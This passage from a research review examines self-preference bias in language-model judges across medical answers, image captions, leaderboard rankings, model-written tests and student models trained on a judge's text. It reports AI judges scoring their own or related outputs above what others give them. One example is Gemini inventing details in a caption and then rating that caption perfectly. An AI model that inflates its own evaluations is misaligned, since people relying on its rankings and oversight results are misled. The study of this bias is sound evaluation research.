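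On 100 questions, the researchers then removed the five criteria and asked the judges only for a ranking by overall quality. The average rank bias was +1.26, so the criteria had not caused the bias. On 200 questions, they told the judges which model had written each answer, and the bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. Hiding the names is therefore unlikely to remove self-preference.

They also tested 200 simulated consultations, in which each of the eight models played the doctor and a Mistral model played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 places, about half as large as for the single questions, and did not clearly depend on length. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations fell from first place at two turns to last at eight, but the model ranked its own conversations higher than the outside judges did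 at every length.

Blinded physician review was incomplete when the paper appeared. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked the answers once under each condition. The results are good evidence that the judges' rankings differ in ways that favor their own answers, but they can't show which judge's ranking a physician would prefer.

### Judges that look at images

Self-preference also appears in judges that assess text about images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most were small open models.

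The researchers averaged the scores each judge gave each caption writer. They then put all the judges on a common scale and measured how far each judge's score for a writer was from the other judges' scores for that writer. A self-preference score of 2 means a model rated its own captions two standard deviations above the average judge's rating of them.

All 12 scores were positive, both with and without references. If positive and negative scores were equally likely and independent, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible score with 12 judges is about 3.3.

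These numbers don't measure how many points a caption gains, because a tiny difference can be three standard deviations when the judges nearly agree about a writer. A single outlying judge can also change the other models' results. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B unusually low scores, and leaving LLaVA-1.5 out raised Qwen's self-preference from 0.49 to 0.93.

Human-written references did not reliably reduce self-preference. They roughly halved GPT-4o's, from 1.08 to 0.55, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. In one case, Gemini described stacked wood as beehives and invented a beekeeper, then gave its own caption a perfect score. Most of the other judges scored that caption below their usual average.

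Koyama and colleagues also combined five of the judges, weighting them to fit human ratings. The combination had a self-preference score of 0.15. Its rank correlation with human ratings, out of 100, was about the same as GPT-4o's alone on one set of ratings (56.4 against 56.1) and slightly lower on another (59.0 against 61.5). This is a good result for reducing bias, but it doesn't show that the combination is a better judge overall.

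### When the order changes

A judge's bonus for a model moves it past the model above when the bonus is larger than the gap between them, as in the worked example with systems A and B. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points, which is larger than nine of the 11 gaps between neighbouring models. This didn't change the top of the ranking because GPT-5's lead over the next model was larger than its bonus. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bonus of 1.5 points is larger than only three of the gaps.

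Self-preference can be large and still barely change how models rank. In *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, Claude Opus 4.8 rated agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the difference was 0.75 points greater for Claude agents on a 7-point scale. The two judges' rankings still had a correlation of 0.92, so they could differ in a few places but were similar overall. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose three judges were also among the models tested, found no strong self-preference, and its comparisons between models were stable whichever judge it used.

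A ranking can also be stable because the judge favours every candidate equally. *User as Code* (2026) compared seven systems that store information about a user, all of which used Gemini 3 Flash to write their answers. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the systems identically. This supports the comparison between the systems, but it is little evidence of whether Gemini favours its own text, because any such preference would benefit all seven equally.

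Self-preference can change rankings when the candidates are close. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the related model GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. Grok 4.5, also both a judge and a candidate, showed almost no self-preference. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used four judges on Arena-Hard, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. Some answers were cut off, which may have affected that result.

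A model's vote for itself can change a ranking even when it is only one of eight votes. In the ranking of medical answers, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 4.39. If each model's vote for itself is left out, Sol's average becomes 4.67 and Sonnet's becomes 4.47, so they swap places, while the other six models keep their positions.

Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) that in single comparisons, model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Han and Kim (2026) studied whole rankings in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine older systems and checked the results against the users' votes.

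The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured its own company's systems even more strongly, relative to how it treated the others, but its ranking tied for the closest to the voters' (a Kendall correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order). The voters had already ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, so favouring it could not move it up.

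GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning turned off, produced by far the worst match, with a correlation of 0.17. It favoured Anthropic's systems by about 25 percentage points more than the voters did, and did not favour OpenAI's. A test for self-preference alone would therefore have missed the largest distortion in the experiment.

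## Why do judges favour text like their own?

Benchmark builders normally hide who wrote each answer, but there are four main explanations for how a judge could still favour its own. The judge may recognise its own text and prefer it for that reason. It may prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. It may apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges, so that a model that opens its answers with a caveat also rewards other answers that do. Or it may repeat its own mistakes, since a model that gets a calculation wrong can easily get it wrong again when it checks an answer.

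More than one of these may be true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What else the judge should favour | What should reduce the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Text it mistakes for its own | Disguising its text |
| Familiarity | Any text it finds predictable, including imitations | Rewording its text |
| Same standards | Answers that make the same choices, in any wording | Giving it somebody else's standards |
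| Repeated mistakes | Answers with the same mistake | Giving it the correct answer |

A judge would have to recognise its own answers to favour them for being its own. Otherwise, they benefit because they happen to be familiar, meet its standards or share its errors.

### Does a judge recognise its own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model compared pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and the other by a different model or a person. In separate prompts, each model had to say which summary it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%, and GPT-4 favoured its own more strongly than that.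 Llama 2 was too inconsistent to be a useful judge, as it reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the order of the summaries changed.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training the finished models further on a small set of examples drawn from up to 500 articles. Each example showed two summaries and identified the one the model had written, with no information about quality. After training on 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across versions of the models, preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

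The link also appeared within individual pairs. Before training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary and its confidence that the summary was better had a Kendall correlation of 0.41 on one data set. Training on 500 articles raised this to 0.74 but lowered Llama 2's correlation from 0.73 to 0.58.

As Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. The recognition and preference prompts both ask the model to choose between the same two texts, so a model that has learned to choose its own summary may do so whichever question it is asked. The researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks involving the summaries' length, number of vowels and readability. These fell on the same line, but we would expect that if training a model to make one kind of choice affects its answers to both questions.

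Models may also seem to recognise their own text when they are only choosing the text they prefer. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, asked ten models to pick out the answers they had written. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models were claiming stronger models' answers as their own. The results were similar when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, which suggests that the models were picking the answer they thought best in both cases.

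Newer models don't seem much better at the task. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, one text at a time and asked which of the ten had written it. The models did about as well as chance. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. Identifying the author of a single text is harder than comparing two texts, so GPT-4's earlier success could still be real.

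Roytburg and colleagues reran the news-summary experiment with their control for hard questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each picked their own worse summaries about 20 points less often than they picked other models' worse summaries. This is evidence against self-preference in the original models, although GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were worse. The rerun doesn't test the effect of fine-tuning.

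Disguising the text is a better test of whether recognition causes preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had judges compare answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer gave an option and a short reason for it. Among pairs in which the judge's own option was wrong and the rival's was right, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges recognised their answers less often and chose the correct rival more often. In four additional judges, the share of correct choices rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, and the changes affected judges less when they compared other models' answers.

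This result supports recognition as the explanation, but two unexpected words also make a text less familiar, which could also explain it. Mistral Small improved the most with the synonyms, but its improvement is hard to attribute to lost recognition because it had identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the synonyms were added.

Pombal and colleagues found that, for code, the self-preference ratio of nine open judges was 1.88 when they identified their own answers as theirs and 0.72 when they didn't. This too is consistent with judges favouring text they recognise, but the same pattern could appear if judges claimed any answer that looked correct to them.

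### What happens when a judge is told who wrote the answer?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of a label from the effect of the text by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked them to pick the 20 most useful for one story. Each model did this 30 times. Because the sentences were the same for every model, prose style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The selections still differed enough for a simple program to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

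All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also scored its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave most selections nearly the same scores. Individual judges still varied widely, so biases in opposite directions may cancel out in the average.

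Next, the researchers made 40 pairs for each judge, using some selections more than once. Each pair had one of the judge's own selections and one from another model, and the judge had given the two almost the same scores. The judge then scored them again, now with a label that attributed each selection either to the judge itself or to another language model. Each selection appeared with both labels, one true and one false. These are the average scores:

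| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.43 points, whoever had made the selection. The true source made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence about self-preference because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already scored equally. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for selections labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others.

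A smaller effect appeared with real prose. The researchers had the models write 90 research proposals, then used a model that wasn't a judge to even out their style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

These results show that a judge often favours text when the prompt labels it as the judge's own, but not that a judge can recognise its own text without being told. Real model names may not have the same effect as the words "your own". In the medical rankings of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, showing the names slightly reduced self-preference. Some models may not connect a name with themselves. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

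### Does a judge favour familiar text?

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives each successive word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists of words the model gave a high probability.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found that GPT-4 preferred familiar text even when it had written none of the text itself. GPT-4 rated summaries that 16 older systems had written of 100 news articles, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of human experts. The table shows the average perplexity of summaries rated high or low for coherence.

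| Coherence rating | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |
| 2 out of 5 | 8.15 | 6.80 |

Perplexity differed a lot between the summaries that GPT-4 rated high and low, but hardly at all between those that experts rated high and low. GPT-4's ratings even correlated with the perplexity of the original articles, which the summary writers couldn't control. Stureborg and colleagues calculated perplexity with an older OpenAI model, so the figures only approximate how familiar the text was to GPT-4.

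*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* connected familiarity with self-preference, using votes from Chatbot Arena. Its measure compares how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer and when they prefer the rival's:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the rival's answer | people prefer that one)

The self-preference score is the rate at which a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer, minus the rate when they prefer a rival's. A judge that agrees equally often in both cases scores 0, and one that always picks its own answer scores 1. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the rival's, so it scored 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested. Three of the weaker models had negative scores.

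The 0.52 probably overstates GPT-4's bias because, as with the DBG score, errors in the gold standard make a strong judge look biased. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of the pairs. If that answer was really better in 92% of them and 5% of the votes were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would score about 0.37.

To test familiarity, the researchers sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six open models they examined preferred low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and this preference was nearly the same whether or not the judge had written the answer itself. Newer Llama models, up to Llama 3.1, also preferred low-perplexity answers more than people did, even though they had written none of the answers in the data.

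This is good evidence that familiarity can produce a bias without recognition. But the researchers couldn't calculate GPT-4's perplexities, so they didn't show that familiarity caused its bias, the largest they had found. Text with low perplexity may also have other qualities that judges favour, such as a plain and conventional style.

Familiarity may not fully explain self-preference. If it did, self-preference should disappear among equally familiar texts. For code, Pombal and colleagues still found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 (interval 1.10 to 2.61) among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge. This evidence is only moderate, because answers within that quarter can still differ in perplexity.

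Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as the cause of the bias because their judges didn't favour their own selections of story elements, which should have been familiar. We think this conclusion is too strong. The models all chose from the same sentences, so the experiment removed the familiar wording that would have caused the bias.

### Does a judge apply the same standards twice?

In one example from Chatbot Arena, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Both answers were good, and *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that GPT-4 may choose between such answers by how well they follow the policies it learned in training.

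A model trained to add caveats will also assign them high probability, so familiarity also explains why it prefers an answer that has one. To test this, a third model could rewrite the answer in its own words but keep the caveat. If GPT-4 still preferred the rewritten answer to the plain list, that would suggest the preference comes from GPT-4's standards for a good answer rather than from familiar wording.

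Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Shared standards would explain this, because each model's answers would then meet the other's criteria. But shared training would also make the two models' answers equally familiar and harder to tell apart, so recognition or familiarity could also explain the result.

The experiment with story elements is a more direct test, since each model chose elements for their usefulness and then scored the selections. A model that applied the same standards both times should have scored its own selections higher, but on average the models didn't after the adjustments. But choosing useful elements is a different task from scoring a selection's originality or coherence. The idea is plausible, but it has the least direct evidence of the four.

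### Does a judge repeat its own mistakes?

If a judge without a reference overlooks the mistakes that it would make itself, this should also help other models that make them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this prediction. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

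similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. Both are wrong on 4%, and a third of those times they pick the same wrong option, so they would agree by chance on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The study's measure, CAPA, also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

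The study used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. Each of 39 models answered them twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and nine judges marked the written answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was justified, because the similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

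The similarity measure uses only the multiple-choice answers, so a shared prose style can't raise it directly. But models that choose the same options may also write alike, so style could explain some of the judges' preference. Goel and colleagues say that proving the cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody has a reliable way to do.

Other experiments led Mahbub and Feng to conclude that when two answers match in style, a judge favours the one it agrees with. They had the judge rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own style and expected self-preference to fall. Instead, judges picked their own wrong answers more often than before and became more likely to identify them as their own. Familiar wording does not easily explain this, since both answers were in the judge's style.

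Agreement also explains only part of the preference. When the same researchers attached a reason written by the judge to the rival's correct option, and the rival's reason to the judge's wrong option, the three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct one, so the judge's own text could outweigh its original choice. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated their control using only answers from other models that made exactly the same mistake as the judge. As in their main finding, most of the measured self-preference disappeared but some remained.

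### Why the cause matters

Hiding the authors' names removes only the effect of labels. This helps when a prompt would otherwise identify the judge's own answer, as can happen when a model reviews its own drafts. But most experiments that found self-preference had already hidden the names.

Leaving the judge's own model out of the ranking would be enough if recognition were the only cause, but familiarity can still bias the ranking of the remaining candidates, because they can resemble the judge to different degrees. A model from the same family may write in a similar way, and a developer can train an unrelated model on the judge's text. In the worked example with systems A and B, recognition would give the similarity bonus only to the judge's own model, whereas familiarity gives every candidate some of it. Text written by people may be at a disadvantage, since it is often less predictable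 to a model.

Paraphrasing the answers could reduce a judge's preference for familiar phrasing, but it wouldn't remove bias from standards the judge shares with the model that wrote them. For example, if the judge favours answers with a certain caveat, the caveat will still be there after paraphrasing.

Mistakes that a candidate shares with the judge matter most on factual questions, and they can distort a ranking even when the judge has no preference for any style. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10 questions out of 100. Two candidates are equally accurate, but one makes the same mistake as the judge on six of those questions and the other on two. If the judge accepts every mistake it shares and grades all other answers correctly, the first candidate scores four points higher. A correct reference answer should prevent this if the judge follows it.

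Choosing a judge from another developer is less dependable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A judge can therefore share a candidate's errors even if the two come from different developers.

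## Does the advantage reach questions a model writes and models trained on its text?

A model can have an advantage on a benchmark even when it doesn't judge its own answers. It may do better on questions it wrote, and a model trained on the judge's text may write in a way the judge rates highly. Experiments have found both effects, but the first is mostly small when the questions are in English, and the second is large for some judges and absent for others.

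### Models that write and mark translation tests

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write translation tests, with 200 source texts for each language direction. Models have seen little text in most of the source languages, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English. The model that had written a test then scored each translation from 1 to 6 without a reference translation, and the researchers turned the scores into ranks.

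bias = a model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other two models' tests

Rank 1 is the best, so a negative bias means that a model does better on its own test. (The rank bias in the medical study had the opposite sign.) These are the average ranks over four directions into English:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
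| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

On average, each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on the other two tests, so its bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55.

The researchers also looked at the two roles separately. In one version, the models wrote the tests, but MetricX-QE, a metric that needs no reference translation, scored the translations. In another, the models scored translations of texts people had written.

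| The model's role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Marks translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and marks | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the test raised a model's rank by between a tenth and a quarter of a place. All three models showed more bias when they both wrote and marked the test than when they only wrote it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but in their table writing adds to the bias from marking only for Claude. Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves more on human-written texts than on their own. The researchers caution that the table's middle row uses different texts and isn't directly comparable, but the paper has no other evidence on whether writing adds to the bias from marking.

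The standard of comparison is also weak, because it consists of rankings by two rivals that may favour themselves. Suppose three models translate equally well. Each of the first two ranks itself first and the other two joint second, while the third ranks all three joint first. The third model is fair, but its bias is −1 because it ranks itself 1 and its rivals rank it 2. Part of each figure in the tables may therefore come from the other models' favouritism.

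### Why a model's own texts might suit it

One proposed cause is that a model writes source texts it can translate. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with each source text, which may have steered it away from difficult material even though the scoring ignored the reference. When the researchers asked for source texts alone, Gemini's Bemba texts became much harder to translate, and their MetricX-QE score (lower is better) rose from 2.73 to 8.49. Claude's score barely changed, from 3.89 to 4.07.

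Easier texts might help every translator equally, though. Removing the references also did not remove the bias. For Bemba, when each model both wrote the texts and marked the translations, the bias went from −0.591 to −0.515 for Gemini, from −0.202 to −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.617 to −0.763 for Claude.

The other proposed cause is that each model writes in its own patterns, which it then translates well and scores generously. The prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts still resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's got stuck repeating the same phrase, while none of Claude's did. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times, then translated the text as a normal sentence. Gemini was slightly better than the other models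 at removing the repetition from its own texts. The repetition remained in 81% of its translations from Bemba, compared with 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's.

To test this cause, the researchers picked the 50 most repetitive and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts. When MetricX-QE did the marking, the bias on the varied texts was about a third smaller for Gemini (−0.170 instead of −0.240) and GPT-4.1 (−0.195 instead of −0.296), and it disappeared for Claude (+0.045 instead of −0.205). Variety helped less when the models also did the marking. Gemini's bias still fell from −0.400 to −0.250, but Claude's fell only from −0.685 to −0.600, and the change for GPT-4.1 was not significant. This is consistent with much of the bias coming from the judge rather than the texts.

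### Does it happen in English?

The advantage was much smaller when the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara. The biases ranged from −0.15 to +0.14, with no consistent direction. All three models write varied English, so their texts are harder to tell apart. Xu and colleagues also tried Chinese, but nearly every translation received close to full marks, which left little room for bias to show.

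They then repeated the experiment with chat prompts. Each model wrote prompts, all three answered them, and the writer marked the answers.

| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | +0.005 |
| Korean | +0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

The paper describes the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1's English test also gave both rivals better ranks than the other two tests did, by 0.122 and 0.107 places, probably because it produced more ties. Roughly half of GPT-4.1's −0.205 therefore reflects better ranks for all three models rather than self-preference.

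Three models are too few to generalise from, and newer models may write better Bemba, which should shrink the effect. A test written by a model can also be useful for ranking other models. All three tests ranked the open models Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B in the same order, because they differed widely in quality.

### When the answer key contains the model's mistakes

A model can also gain from a multiple-choice test that it wrote, where no judge is involved. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write questions and answer keys in mathematics and language understanding. Since some tests are harder than others, they compared relative scores:

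relative score = a model's accuracy / the average accuracy of all seven models on the same test

bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

Here a positive number means an advantage, and the average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average accuracy on both tests is 60%, a model that scores 60% on the human-written test would score about 66% on its own mathematics test.

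The researchers then estimated three possible sources of the bias, each with a different mixture of human and model material.

| Source | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the answer key | Human questions with the model's key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, with o3-mini supplying new wording and a new key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
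| Wording | Human questions in the model's wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Mistakes in the answer key account for 67% of the total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are rough because the three parts add up to more than the bias they are meant to explain, and because the annotations came from OpenAI's o3-mini instead of humans.

The largest part of the advantage arises because models repeat in the test the mistakes they made when writing the key. Suppose model A answers "7" to a question 80% of the time and "9" the other 20%, and model B does the reverse. A's answer matches a key written by A with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a key written by B with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over any group of models, a model matches its own key at least as often as it matches a key from a random member of the group, whichever answer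 is correct.

This is encouraging for benchmarks with human-verified references. If people work out each answer themselves, they should remove most of this advantage, and the choice and wording of the questions appear to add little. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about first-person videos from wearable cameras, avoids model-written answer keys. Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates, and fixed rules derive the answers from existing video annotations.

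Some models were exceptions. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B generally did worse on model-written tests than on human-written ones in both subjects. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, since the model had probably seen the human-written questions in training. A statistical test for contamination supported this explanation, but it flags models that score higher on a benchmark than their scores on synthetic tests would predict, so it comes close to measuring the same gap again. Contamination can distort the figures for single models, but not the averages of 0.103 and 0.058, because the seven relative scores on the human-written test always average 1. If contamination raises one score, the others fall by the same total.

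Their remedy, also called Silencer, has the models work on one another's tests. They share lists of topics, reword one another's questions and revise their answer keys after seeing the others' answers. The method then merges the tests, giving more weight to those that agree with the merged result. In mathematics, the bias fell from 0.121 to 0.100 before the tests were merged and to 0.014 afterward. The correlation with results on the human-written benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

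Merging accounted for most of the reduction in bias, since each model had then written only a fraction of the questions. Revising the keys alone reduced the bias only to 0.111, a surprisingly small drop if mistakes in the keys cause two thirds of the bias. This is probably because the model that wrote a key also made the final decision on its revision.

### Tests of search systems

Researchers who build tests for search engines have found mixed evidence of the same advantage. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) used queries written by GPT-4 and by T5, an older Google model, and found little or no bias toward search systems built on the same model. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 queries from the same competition and found some bias. When GPT-4 rather than people judged the search results,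 systems built on GPT models gained 0.032 more than traditional systems on one measure that runs from 0 to 1. On a second measure, the difference was not significant.

That result concerns GPT-4 as a judge. The regression behind it has no term for whether queries written by GPT-4 favour GPT systems. Rahmani and colleagues see that pattern in their plots, but GPT-4 wrote only 18 of the queries.

A model-written test can also rank models badly without favouring its writer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used questions and answers written by GPT-4o to test systems that look up documents before they reply. The rankings mostly agreed with those from human-written questions when the systems differed only in how they looked up documents. But when the systems used different language models to write replies, agreement was often poor, and some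 rankings were partly reversed. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's style may have favoured GPT-4o, but its questions were also simpler and more specific than people's. The rankings disagreed even on measures that use no reference answer, so the questions must have caused some of the disagreement.

### Models trained on the judge's text

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger one, called the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked in *Preference Leakage* whether a judge favours students whose teacher is related to it. They distinguish three relationships between teacher and judge: they are the same model, one inherits from the other (through further training or training on its output), or they belong to the same family.

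In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each model's answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to avoid any style already learned from another model. The three models that wrote the answers then judged pairs of the trained copies on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

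One comparison shows how the score works. GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it:

(55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 0.199

The same calculation for Gemini's student, which scored 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, gives 16.9%. The preference leakage score is the average of the two results, 18.4%. Each judge scored its own student about 9 percentage points above the two judges' average for that student, which was enough to make it the winner under that judge.

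This table gives the scores for all the pairs, averaged over the two benchmarks. The researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
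| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The effect is large in some pairs and nearly absent in others. A score near zero doesn't prove that both judges are fair, since they may have the same bias, and a high score doesn't show which one is biased. To find out which judges were biased, the researchers had three people compare answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the human votes, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least, which is consistent with the table.

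The closer the relationship, the larger the effect. These scores all come from Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original teachers or judges:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher was itself a student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation (e.g. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation (e.g. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

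In the second row, a Mistral student wrote the training answers for a fresh copy of Mistral, so the advantage persisted through two rounds of training on model-written answers. The last row is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 is both more distantly related and a weaker judge, and inconsistent verdicts would also lower the score.

When the researchers trained students on a mix of the related teacher's answers and other data, the score rose with the teacher's share, with no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

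Familiarity or shared standards seem to be a better explanation than recognition for why the judges favour these students. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked the judges which of two answers came from their own student, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%. The teachers had still left traces in the text, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time.

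Style explains part of the advantage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. For Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The remaining advantage could come from leftover style or from choices about content that the student learned from its teacher.

The evidence from real rankings is limited. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on the output of GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. A shift that small in three models could easily have other causes.

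### Why leaving out the judge's own answers isn't enough

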